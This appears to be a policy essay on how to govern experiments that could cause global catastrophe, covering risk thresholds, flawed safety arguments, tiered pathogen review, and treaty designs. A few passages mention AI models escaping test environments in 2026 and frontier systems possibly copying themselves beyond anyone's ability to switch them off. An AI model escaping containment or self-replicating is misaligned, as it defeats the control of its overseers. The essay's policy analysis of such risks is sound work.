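| Basis of the limit | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths allowed |
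|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported figure | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| Airline accidents | 1 in 10 million, once | 800 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion per year | 8 per year |
| No more than one expected death | 1 in 8 billion, once | 1 |
| British radiation rules | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year | About one every 125,000 years |
| The same, counting future lives | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> per year | About one every trillion years |

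People who agreed fully about the physics could still disagree by a factor of more than a thousand trillion about how much risk is acceptable. Kent wants society to agree on limits well before anyone proposes a risky experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the outcome. That would be better than letting each laboratory choose its own limit afterwards. But a monitoring regime can't wait until everyone agrees on how much to value people who may live in a billion years.

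### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Even an agreed limit would be hard to apply, because the reported probability may be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a safety report gives the chance of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

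P(X|A) is the figure in the report, P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of a disaster if it does.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that its argument looks solid, so the chance of a serious flaw is only 1 in 1,000, and that the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is 1 in 10,000.

- If the argument is sound, it contributes 0.999 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, or almost exactly one in a billion.
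- If the argument is flawed, it contributes 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-4</sup>, or one in ten million.

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for each of the two unknown probabilities in their example and get a total of about 1 in a million. But if the chance of disaster given a flaw were only 1 in a billion, the total would be no higher than the report's figure.

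#### How often are arguments flawed?

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the leading journals do. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The CERN paper on RHIC needed about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the paper would be about 1 in 300.

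A prediction can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons, about twice the highest prediction. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

Pressure from managers can also distort an estimate. Price gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that they estimated the chance at about 1 in 100. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them.

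#### What happens after a flaw?

The weak point of this method is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, for which there is usually no evidence. Ord and colleagues calculated that for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), this chance would have to be below 0.15% if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They thought it too bold to assume such a low number without a separate argument.

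That seems too cautious for this collider. Most mistakes in a safety report would not make it dangerous. An error in the calculation about white dwarfs, for example, would not stop black holes from evaporating. Someone who worries about flaws still has to explain how the disaster would happen despite everything else physicists know.

But the method does show why extremely small probabilities deserve little trust. Johnson quotes Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the LHC's safety review, speaking of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. The chance that people have made a mistake is so much larger that a monitor can learn almost nothing from such a number except that the physicist is confident.

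Several independent safety arguments reduce the risk from error more than a single argument that gives a lower probability of disaster. If three arguments were fully independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 when all three were flawed, the risk from error would be 1 in 10<sup>13</sup>. As a yearly risk, that would still be a hundred times the limit Kent took from radiation rules. Real arguments are also rarely fully independent. Kent notes that the theoretical case for RHIC and the evidence from the Moon share some assumptions.

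No experiment with a possible route to disaster could therefore prove that it met Kent's strictest limits. Monitors can still rank experiments roughly and ask what makes a safety argument more likely to be wrong. Johnson proposes five such questions for judges, which would suit a monitoring body equally well:

- Does the argument rest on weak or untested theory?
- Was the scientific work careless?
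- Did the reviewers believe too readily, or neglect something?
- Do they depend on the people who want to run the experiment?
- Did anyone lie or fake results?

### Would a wide scope stop science?

Defenders of free research can object that, by this reasoning, every experiment has some chance of destroying the world, because any safety argument might be wrong. A regime that covered every such experiment would have to review all of science. This objection almost applies to Taleb and colleagues, who treat the harm of total ruin as infinite, so that any real chance of it outweighs any possible benefit.

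If an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin and people repeat it 10,000 times, the chance of ruin is about 63%. Monitors should therefore consider a whole series of similar experiments, even if each one looks safe enough. But if they treat ruin as infinitely bad, a one in a billion risk is as unacceptable as a 10% risk, and no regulator could set priorities that way.

#### Showing how it could happen

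A better reply is to require a plausible mechanism for catastrophe. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their method would forbid someone to drop a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't lead to disaster, but there is no known way it would, and holding on to it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two imaginary risks cancel out.

Hansson has a similar pair of tests. The first is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect of equal importance. The second is whether the feared outcome is just as likely without the action. His example is nanotechnology, engineering on the scale of molecules, which some people feared would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Any useful new technology might do that, so it is no particular reason to stop nanotechnology.

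The worry about a more contagious influenza virus passes the second test, since research on a harmless soil bacterium could not start an influenza pandemic. The test of opposite effects is harder, because virologists say that research on more contagious influenza viruses may help prevent a pandemic. That is a reason to examine the particular project's benefits. But the danger is still less empty than that of the pencil, because the laboratory would create the virus immediately, while the benefit would depend on many further steps.

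Precedent shortens the list further. A collider that only repeats what cosmic rays do everywhere can skip a full review, but its operators should have to explain any difference that might matter, such as slower particles. A new experiment without a precedent would need review only if someone could also describe how it might cause a global disaster, which answers Yudkowsky's objection.

A regime that required a mechanism would miss surprises like the mousepox virus, so it would also need a duty, like the one in the American policy of 2026, to stop and report unexpectedly dangerous results. Hansson also suggests that a vague worry deserves a closer look if the technology is new, its effects have no limits in space or time, or it disturbs a complex system that is in balance.

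Critics sometimes compare warnings about AI to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening an enormous harm that is almost certainly imaginary. Price agrees that a regime can't give in to every such threat, and he would rely on experts to sort them. He doesn't think the comparison fits AI, because many leading scientists consider the risk far from tiny.

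### Three levels of review

Even with these limits, many projects would remain, and not all of them need review by an international committee. Steinbruner and colleagues worked out how to divide such projects in pathogen research. Their proposal would have made review compulsory everywhere, including in companies and government laboratories.

| Level | Examples of the research covered | Time to decide |
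|---|---|---|
| Local committee | Making an unlisted agent more virulent or transmissible | 45 days |
| National authority | Making a listed agent or its close relatives more virulent or transmissible | 60 days |
| International authority | Work with eradicated agents or in the highest-containment laboratories; giving an agent a new host | 45 days |

Scientists and laboratories would need licences. A researcher would describe the project in an online form, and the appropriate body would weigh its risks against its benefits. That body could approve the plan, ask for a safer design or reject it. A local committee could also refer a project to a higher body. If an approved project produced something more dangerous than expected, the researcher would have to work with the higher body on how to handle the results.

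The scheme would have affected few researchers. A survey of articles published in the United States between 2000 and mid-2005 found that the rules would have applied to less than 1% of publications on bacteria, viruses or prions, and to 2,574 researchers. Of these, 2,119 would have dealt only with a local committee and 185 only with the international authority. Steinbruner and colleagues thought the international body might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, several times the budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate.

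#### Why not just use a list of germs?

Steinbruner and colleagues criticise lists of dangerous agents for including both too much and too little. Anthrax was on the American list although it rarely spreads between people. The H1N1 influenza virus that killed tens of millions in 1918 was not added until October 2005.

One proposal is to place each pathogen on a chart according to how easily it spreads and how badly it harms those it infects. A research technique can move a pathogen across the chart. If it could move the pathogen into a more dangerous zone, the rules for that zone would apply as soon as anyone recognised the possibility. There are no agreed measurements for most pathogens, so in practice the proposal relies on categories of experiment.

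Applying those categories to some experiments described earlier is a fair way to test them.

| Experiment | Category it seems to fit | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Mousepox virus with an added mouse gene | Putting a host's gene into a relative of a listed agent | National |
| Kawaoka's influenza virus, which combined genes from bird and human strains | Mixing bird and human influenza | International |
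| Fouchier's influenza virus, a mutated bird strain | Making a listed agent more transmissible | National, unless moved up |
| Recreated horsepox | Rebuilding a virus that no longer circulates | International |
| Mirror bacterium | Making an unlisted agent from scratch | Local, unless moved up |

The categories would have handled the mousepox experiment well. They would have required national review before anyone knew the result, because smallpox was on the list and mousepox belongs to the same family. They would also have sent the horsepox experiment to the right level of review. But a strict reading would have sent the two influenza projects to different levels, even though they had the same aim and similar dangers. Mirror life, which may be the most dangerous of all, would have started with a local committee that might have had only five members.

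This happens because even a list of experiments includes only what its writers thought of. The power to move a project to a higher level is therefore essential, and both the local committee and an outside body should have it. The top level could also be narrower, since it covers all work in the highest-containment laboratories, including work on viruses that kill many of the people they infect but spread too poorly to threaten the whole world. This breadth may be why the survey found more researchers at the international level than at the national level, which had only 133.

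In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, Harris (2008) presented the proposal for an international authority to a meeting of experts on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. She said that oversight had to reassure scientists that they would not be regulated excessively. The authority would have had the power to forbid research, and Steinbruner and colleagues accepted that American courts would have to hear appeals against its decisions. Governments never set it up. A regime that started with compulsory notice and non-binding advice would give up some protection, but more governments might join.

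### Six experiments compared

Other fields could use the same levels with different measures of danger, such as collision energy, the weight of particles released or the abilities of an AI model. The table applies the tests to one experiment of each kind, including an aerosol trial that releases only a few kilograms.

| Experiment | Worst case | Could anyone stop it? | Would it spread by itself? | Has nature done it safely? | Chance of the worst case | Could outsiders monitor it? |
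|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-ion collider run | The Earth is destroyed | No | Yes | Very nearly | Negligible, according to physicists | Easily |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Severe pandemic | Slowly, at great cost | Yes | No | Low for each project, but disputed | With declarations and visits |
| Mirror bacterium | Ecosystems collapse | Probably not | Yes, if it finds food | No | Unknown | With difficulty |
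| Stratospheric aerosol trial | No direct global harm | Yes | No | Yes, in volcanic eruptions | Practically zero | Only if someone reports it |
| Mars sample return | A harmful organism escapes | Probably not | Only if it can live here | Partly, through meteorites | Probably very low, but nobody can calculate it | Easily |
| Frontier AI training run | People lose control of AI for good | Disputed | Perhaps, by copying itself | No | Experts disagree widely | Large runs, yes |

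Reasonable people would fill in some of these cells differently, though not every disagreement affects what a regime should do.

For colliders, people disagree about how much to rely on theory. A physicist may regard the chance of disaster as zero, while someone who shares Kent's view may want stronger evidence from nature. Both could accept an outside review before a new machine starts and after each major upgrade, because the review would cost very little compared with the collider.

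The entry in the pathogen row depends on the virus. Adapting a mild virus that most people are already immune to is much less dangerous than adapting H5N1. People also disagree about whether vaccines would arrive in time and how likely a laboratory leak is. International review should cover any project that could plausibly start a pandemic, and national bodies could review the others.

Someone who doubts that mirror bacteria could feed themselves in the wild will see little danger in making them, but would still lose very little by accepting a requirement for international approval.

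Opponents of the aerosol trial might object that the row leaves out what they mostly fear, which is what the trial would lead to, at worst a badly managed attempt to control the climate. But almost any research can lead to something else, so a regime that counted every later use would have no clear boundary. Taleb and colleagues observe that many small doses usually do much less harm than one large dose, which suggests a limit based on the weight of material released. A national register would be enough for trials below that limit, but other countries should have a say in larger ones.

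For a Mars sample, people would fill in the precedent cell differently depending on how much they trust the evidence from meteorites. Their disagreement need not change the precautions, because planetary protection already treats the sample as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

The AI row is the most disputed. Developers have trained thousands of models without a catastrophe, and an optimist could call that a precedent. But each new generation has abilities that earlier ones lacked, so the past runs were not quite the same experiment. People also disagree about whether anyone could switch off a system that had copied itself to other computers.

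In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the harm AI was already doing. Price replied that governments can do both. He also argued that the two sides don't carry an equal burden of proof, because ignoring a real danger would do far more harm than investigating a false one. This is a persuasive argument for investigating the danger, but a weaker one for stopping a training run, since a delay could also lead to deaths if the model would have helped to cure diseases.

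The escapes from test environments in 2026 show that models can get past barriers, which is part of the mechanism, but not that a model could take control of the world or would try to. This is enough to justify international notice of the largest training runs and an outside check of how developers contain them. Whether anyone outside the company should also have to approve a run depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, the entry in the table on which experts would disagree most.

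## Should there be one regime for all such experiments or several?

Several specialised regimes are more realistic than one treaty, and probably better at checking the experiments they already cover. The main argument for a single regime is that specialised ones deal badly with new hazards that none of them is responsible for. A small common office could take charge of such hazards without replacing the specialised regimes, but similar offices at the United Nations have had little power.

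### One treaty for all dangerous technologies

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a binding treaty that would begin with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He thought that, of the three, only bioengineering could already cause a global catastrophe, but that the other two might later.

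Wilson wants one treaty partly because he expects the technologies to merge. An AI system might design an organism, or engineers might pack a modified germ into a particle that opens only when it detects certain genes in a person's DNA. Separate regulators could each assume that another was responsible for such a project. The AI-designed viruses of 2026 suggest that he was right to worry, since no single set of rules covers both their design on a computer and their production in a laboratory.

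He also wants the same rules everywhere. Richard Seed, an American physicist, once threatened to clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Countries that compete to develop a technology may neglect safety, and each will fear that strict rules at home would hurt its own companies. These are good arguments for worldwide rules, but worldwide rules don't require a single treaty covering every technology. A treaty on pathogens alone could also bind every country.

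An expert body of scientists, lawyers, government officials and civil society representatives would run the system. It would have powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and could require permits, set laboratory safety rules and ban a technology altogether.

The experts would act when they saw "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk was unacceptably high. Wilson's example is a swarm of microscopic robots that search for oil underground. If they found such grounds, every member state would have to restrict the robots, or prohibit them until scientists knew more. The developers could then try to show that the concern was mistaken.

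When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, even after a lot of research, the experts could demand affordable precautions against the worst outcome, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. They could also forbid scientists from making certain deadly viruses until there is a vaccine that could prevent a worldwide disaster.

Many treaties contain a much weaker form of precaution. The UN climate convention, for example, says only that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Wilson prefers the approach of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, which requires governments to act in the interest of the species when the facts are uncertain.

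Under Wilson's treaty, dangerous laboratories would register internationally, announce certain experiments in advance and open their records to inspectors. Scientists would have to report colleagues who broke the rules, as American lawyers must. Another group of experts could order researchers to remove dangerous details from a paper. In the bird flu dispute, such a group would have had the authority that the American advisory board lacked. But that authority would not have made the decision easier, since the board changed its mind within a few months.

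#### Adding a new technology

Wilson wanted the treaty to cover more than the three technologies he had named. The experts could draft a resolution to add another technology, and it would bind every member once a simple or two-thirds majority approved it. With 190 members, that would take 96 or 127 votes.

His model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the limits on a chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds even those who voted against it. However, this works only for chemicals the treaty already lists. Adding new ones takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016, members agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, but the amendment took effect only in 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

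Wilson is therefore asking governments for more than they accepted in Montreal. They would have to agree in advance to obey rules on technologies that nobody has invented yet, even if they vote against those rules.

#### An existing organisation or a new one?

Wilson suggests placing the treaty under an existing organisation such as the United Nations, which has money and influence. Wilson and Baum (2013) compare the candidate organisations in a shorter piece, *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*.

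| Body | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Most common source of global treaties | Only governments and certain UN bodies can put a subject on its agenda |
| UN Economic and Social Council | Open to thousands of private organisations | Carries less weight in making treaties |
| WHO | Already works on genetic engineering | AI and geoengineering are mostly outside its health mandate |
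| UNESCO | Experience with the ethics of technology | Usually prefers non-binding texts |
| OECD | Scientific and economic expertise | Only 34 member countries at the time |
| UN Environment Programme | Has launched several treaties | Engineered viruses and AI seem to be outside its mandate |

Wilson and Baum lean towards a new body that would first study the technologies and later draft a treaty. They cite the UN Forum on Forests, which the Economic and Social Council created in 2000, as an example of how to set one up, but there is still no binding treaty on forests. Their better precedent is the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which drafted CITES. The Union first called for such a treaty in 1963, and governments agreed on one ten years later.

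### A general reviewer

A single country could adopt the review system that Richard Posner suggested in his 2004 book. The US Congress would require scientists in certain fields, such as high-energy physics, to submit their projects to a federal board on catastrophic risks. According to Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, the board would forbid any project that created "an undue risk to human survival". Posner called his proposals "highly tentative". He also considered having other technologically advanced countries pass similar laws.

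The review board in the 2026 American policy on gain-of-function research is a narrow version of the one Posner proposed, so a government may accept such a reviewer, at least for work it funds. But a national board has authority only within its own country, so Posner's would have had none over CERN.

Someone would also have to decide which projects the board reviews. Posner saw this problem in a related idea, a special court for scientific disputes. He expected "endless haggling" over which cases belonged there, and thought it would be hard to separate catastrophic risks from lesser ones. Naming the fields in the law would avoid some of the haggling, but a new field would then go unreviewed until Congress added it.

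#### Judging the safety assessment instead of the science

The people who understand an experiment often want it to go ahead, which is a problem for any board or court. To get around this, Arvidsson suggests that the reviewer judge only whether the safety assessment is reliable enough for the experiment to begin now, without deciding which scientists are right or estimating the probability of a disaster.

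Arvidsson bases this test on Johnson's questions for judges and divides it into four "deficiency factors":

- Defective theory. A reviewer should be more suspicious if the theory behind the assessment is new, or if recent papers keep overturning one another.
- Faulty work. An assessment with many assumptions and complicated calculations has more places for a mistake to hide, especially if nobody independent has repeated the work.
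- Credulity and neglect. The reviewer would ask whether staff can raise safety concerns freely, whether they face a tight deadline, and whether they listen to outsiders.
- Bias and influence. Assessors may work for the organisation that wants the experiment, or their careers may depend on it.

These problems can make one another worse. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the physical failure. The agency had relied on past success and discouraged dissent, which makes an organisation more likely to overlook an error in its calculations.

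If the reviewer had reasonable doubts, the experiment would have to wait. The scientists could end the delay by removing the reason for doubt, for example by letting outsiders redo the assessment. Arvidsson would allow a court, a new international agency or an existing organisation to act as the reviewer. An agency might work better than a court because it could step in long before the machine was finished.

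Arvidsson thinks that such a reviewer could have delayed the first atomic bomb test. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission less than seven years earlier, no outsider had checked the calculations, and Germany had already surrendered. The best-known report on igniting the atmosphere came after the test, so a reviewer in July 1945 would not have had it. A government at war might also not have obeyed the reviewer.

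The test would allow some unusual experiments. In 2014 physicists on the CUORE experiment in Italy cooled about 400 kilograms of copper to within a hundredth of a degree of absolute zero. As far as anyone knows, nothing that large gets so cold in nature. But no theory had linked cold copper to a disaster, so Arvidsson expects the experiment would probably have passed an assessment.

However, nobody seems to have written an assessment for CUORE, so Arvidsson's reviewer would have no document to judge. Another law would have to require an assessment. Arvidsson points to a model regulation by Manfred Kohler, under which an authority would register and authorise risky projects and accept anonymous tips about them.

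The proposal is also narrow. It covers accidents that could end humanity but not deliberate misuse, and a developer could avoid it by arguing that some people would survive.

A more serious problem is that new fields do worst on these factors. In AI, theory is young, papers go out of date within months, and companies mostly assess their own models. A strict reviewer might find every assessment unreliable and delay all the largest training runs. That would amount to a moratorium, which some people would welcome, but governments that want one should adopt it openly. Arvidsson also mentions, as one possible standard, waiting until a theory has gone a hundred years without a serious upset, but few governments would wait that long for a useful technology.

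### Several regimes with better links

The best evidence on how separate regimes perform is Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 survey of eight kinds of hazard: AI, asteroids, climate change, solar geoengineering, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, unknown risks, and a combined group of pandemics and biological and chemical warfare. They also looked at inequality and ecological collapse, which they called drivers because both make societies more vulnerable to the hazards. They found institutions with different members and mandates, and no central body with the power to coordinate them or look out for new dangers.

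Each group of institutions is a regime complex, a set of bodies that work on the same problem with no single body in charge. Having several bodies can be an advantage. For example, separate treaties cover nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons, so inspectors can visit reactors even though the test ban has never entered into force. If one treaty had covered both, the deadlock over testing might have held up the inspections too.

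When two treaties overlap, one can also fill a gap in the other. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, falls under both the BWC and the CWC. Only the CWC has inspectors, but one inspectorate is enough to cover ricin.

The international arrangement for asteroids is modest but works well. A UN committee on outer space is at the centre, but space agencies and astronomers do most of the work, sharing their observations and studying how to deflect an asteroid. Asteroids are an unusually easy case, because nobody profits from them or needs to keep them secret. Even so, Rhodes and Kemp worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew.

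#### What nobody is in charge of

The survey also shows that a more likely hazard can be neglected when nobody compares the hazards. According to Rhodes and Kemp, a supervolcano erupts about once in 17,000 years, while an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe hits once in several hundred thousand. The eruption is therefore more than ten times as likely, but no global organisation is responsible for supervolcanoes, and countries don't share a standard system of alert levels.

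Weapons treaties have a similar imbalance. The chemical weapons inspectorate has more than a hundred times as many staff as the BWC's support unit, although a germ could kill far more people than a poison. This imbalance arose because governments negotiated the two treaties separately and the attempt to give the BWC an inspectorate failed, not because governments compared the dangers.

A central office could point out such imbalances but might not be able to correct them. The UN Environment Programme is supposed to coordinate the UN's environmental treaties, but Rhodes and Kemp report that it has struggled for lack of resources. The Global Environment Facility, which funds projects under several of these treaties, probably has more influence. If so, governments might connect regimes more effectively through a shared budget than through another committee.

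An office of this kind could start by taking a single notice about an experiment from a laboratory or government and passing it to every regime that might be concerned. If none of them accepted responsibility, the office would have to arrange a review itself. Governments would have to agree to send the notices, but the office would not need the power to forbid anything.

Recent proposals mostly add to the existing patchwork. The forum on mirror life, the 2025 treaty on AI training and the Joint Assessment Mechanism for outbreaks would each cover one kind of hazard.

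### Surveillance or self-restraint?

Nick Bostrom has given the strongest argument for central control, although he has reservations about it. In 2019 he compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (good) or grey (harmful but not disastrous). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one mainly through luck. If anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from household materials, he argues, a few angry people could have destroyed one city after another.

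Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, a world that discovers a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, could survive only with safeguards it now lacks. These include surveillance close enough for police to stop people before they act, and a global authority capable of decisive action. Bostrom concedes that such a system might not be desirable, all things considered.

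Most of the experiments that worry people today need rare skills or expensive equipment, so a regime can monitor a few hundred laboratories and data centres without watching everybody. If almost anyone could make a pandemic virus at home, registering laboratories would achieve little, and Bostrom's argument for wide surveillance would be hard to reject. Wide surveillance could also help create a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

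#### The case for governing from within

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that science is so varied that it needs "an almost federated system" rather than a choice between central control and leaving scientists alone. She counts everything that steers research as governance, including training, laboratory culture, funders and professional societies as well as laws.

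Her main historical example began in 1974, when American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied, even though nobody had been harmed. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that riskier experiments needed stricter containment. Official American guidelines followed in June 1976.

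Scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments at once and had national rules within two years, while members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months to add one group of nerve agents to its list of controlled chemicals. But insiders tend to work on the problems they see as their own. Almost everyone at the Asilomar conference was a biologist, and the agenda left out biological weapons and gene therapy.

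Sundaram also studied community laboratories, where amateurs do biology outside universities. She found that they often interview applicants, require people to work with a partner, and follow a shared code of ethics, though many outsiders imagine them as lawless. This is reassuring about the members, but we can infer little from it about somebody who avoids such places and works alone.

#### Where self-governance fails

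In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although most experts thought it was far too early to try. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but had not made them public. A norm can fail even when nearly everyone shares it, because one person can break it and colleagues may be reluctant to report the violation.

Sundaram recognises some of these weaknesses. Doctoral students depend on their supervisors for money, equipment and direction, so they are badly placed to object to a reckless project. In pathogen research, questions about safety and security have usually come from outsiders. That is a considerable weakness, because this is the field where an accident could most easily start a pandemic.

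In AI, a 2017 survey cited by Rhodes and Kemp found 45 projects trying to build very advanced systems, only 15 of which were doing safety research. Developers now do much more safety research, but they also compete much harder.

Mirror life is the best recent case for self-governance, because scientists warned about it before any regulator did. But self-governance can't bind a company that disagrees, so it is most useful early, before governments have understood the problem.

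Len Fisher and Anders Sandberg criticise schemes that start from a favoured form of government and then try to fit the risks into it. They would first ask what any arrangement must be able to do, given that catastrophic risks interact and can change suddenly. This is a fair criticism both of people who start from world government and of people who start from the freedom of scientists.

### Where the designs differ

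| Design | Who could stop an experiment? | How does a new hazard come in? | Whose consent does it need? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's treaty | International experts | Majority vote of member states | Most countries with relevant laboratories | Governments would have to give up a lot of power |
| Posner's board | National board | The legislature adds a field | One country | It stops at the border |
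| Arvidsson's review | Court or agency, for a time | Somebody writes a safety assessment | Depends on who sets it up | Another law must require the assessment |
| Linked regimes | Mostly national authorities | A common office finds a regime for it | Members of each regime | Powers vary from field to field |
| Self-governance | Scientists, funders and institutions | Scientists raise the alarm | Nobody's | It doesn't bind people who disagree |
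| Wide surveillance | Global authority | The authority decides | Nearly every country, unless by force | Abuse of power |

Some of these designs could work together. For example, the experts under Wilson's treaty or the staff of a common office could use Arvidsson's factors to decide whether they had reasonable grounds for concern.

#### Can one group of experts serve every field?

Every regime needs its own specialists, because a virologist can't check how fast a black hole would grow. But much of Arvidsson's test requires no special knowledge of the field. Someone who knows how to look for conflicts of interest, untested assumptions and careless arithmetic could help review both colliders and virus projects.

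Several regimes could share a pool of experts without merging, so shared expertise is a weaker argument for one treaty than it first appears. The argument is stronger for projects that combine fields, where a joint review would catch more than two separate ones. Two regimes can agree to review such a project jointly, but they need to hear of it in time.

#### How quickly could the rules change?

Voluntary rules can change fastest because nobody has to ratify them. A general treaty might be the next fastest, because governments could add a technology to it instead of negotiating a new treaty. This advantage depends on governments adopting additions by majority vote. If each government insisted on ratifying every addition, the treaty might be as slow to change as the London Protocol, whose 2013 amendment on ocean fertilisation was still not in force twelve years later.

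The International Health Regulations offer a compromise, since amendments bind every state that doesn't object in time. A similar rule for dangerous experiments would probably bring in most countries quickly but lose some of those with the most laboratories, as the United States' rejection of the 2024 amendments suggests.

#### Would governments agree?

Wilson and Baum acknowledge that governments suffer from "treaty fatigue". Some poorer countries can't afford to administer more agreements, while some richer ones dislike international law or don't want to pay for it. One general treaty would at least require fewer meetings and reports than five separate ones.

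A general treaty would also require countries to agree on many more subjects at once. A dispute over exports can already hold up the Biological Weapons Convention's talks on verification. A general treaty would bring disputes over AI chips, climate experiments and scientific publishing into the same negotiation, and any of them could block agreement on the rest.

The WHO's recent experience is also discouraging. Its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of talks, but they left one of the hardest subjects, how countries share pathogens and the resulting benefits, to a later annex. The United States had already withdrawn from the talks, and left the WHO in January 2026. If governments find it this hard to agree on pandemics soon after living through one, a treaty on disasters that have never happened is unlikely in the near future.

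An agreement covering one kind of experiment would need fewer signatures than one covering them all. A handful of space agencies could settle the rules for Martian samples, and CERN's member states could require an outside review of its next collider without asking anyone else. But somebody would have to negotiate each agreement, and a hazard with no obvious group of countries to take it up might never get one.

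#### How much power would one body have?

Wilson would let member states overrule the experts, but only by a majority or two-thirds vote. With 190 members and a two-thirds rule, 64 states could keep a ban in force even if the other 126 wanted to lift it. This would protect the experts from pressure by a few powerful countries, but it would also make the experts' mistakes harder to correct.

A mistaken ban under a worldwide regime applies everywhere. With several regimes, or different national rules, somebody can usually show that the ban was unnecessary by doing the work safely elsewhere. This is a good reason to avoid uniform rules for most research. But there is a good case for uniform rules on mirror bacteria, because a single country that mistakenly allowed the work could harm all the others.

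Central records carry a risk too, because a register of the world's most dangerous experiments would be very useful to a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service. The common office could reduce this risk by recording who is doing what kind of work and where, and leaving the technical details with the laboratories.

#### Would a broad mandate neglect the likeliest dangers?

Suppose a general office receives 100 notices a year, 80 about pathogens, 10 about physics and 10 about the climate, and can examine 21 of the projects. If it divides its time equally among the three fields, it will examine seven projects in each. That is 70% of the physics and climate projects but only 9% of the pathogen projects, which are probably the most dangerous.

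A sensible director would not divide the time equally. But international bodies often share out posts and money so that every group gets something, and a subject in the news can attract more attention than it deserves. Wilson's choice of technologies shows how hard it is to set priorities in advance. AI has become a pressing concern sooner than most people expected in 2013, while swarms of self-copying microscopic robots remain hypothetical. If a treaty had set up a permanent department for each of his three technologies, a third of the effort would now be misdirected towards these robots.

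Specialised regimes avoid this because each has its own staff and budget. They have the opposite problem, since a well-funded regime keeps its money even when the danger is greater elsewhere. A common office could regularly publish a comparison of the hazards and of what governments spend on each, which would cost little and need no treaty. Governments could ignore the comparison, but they could no longer claim to be uninformed.
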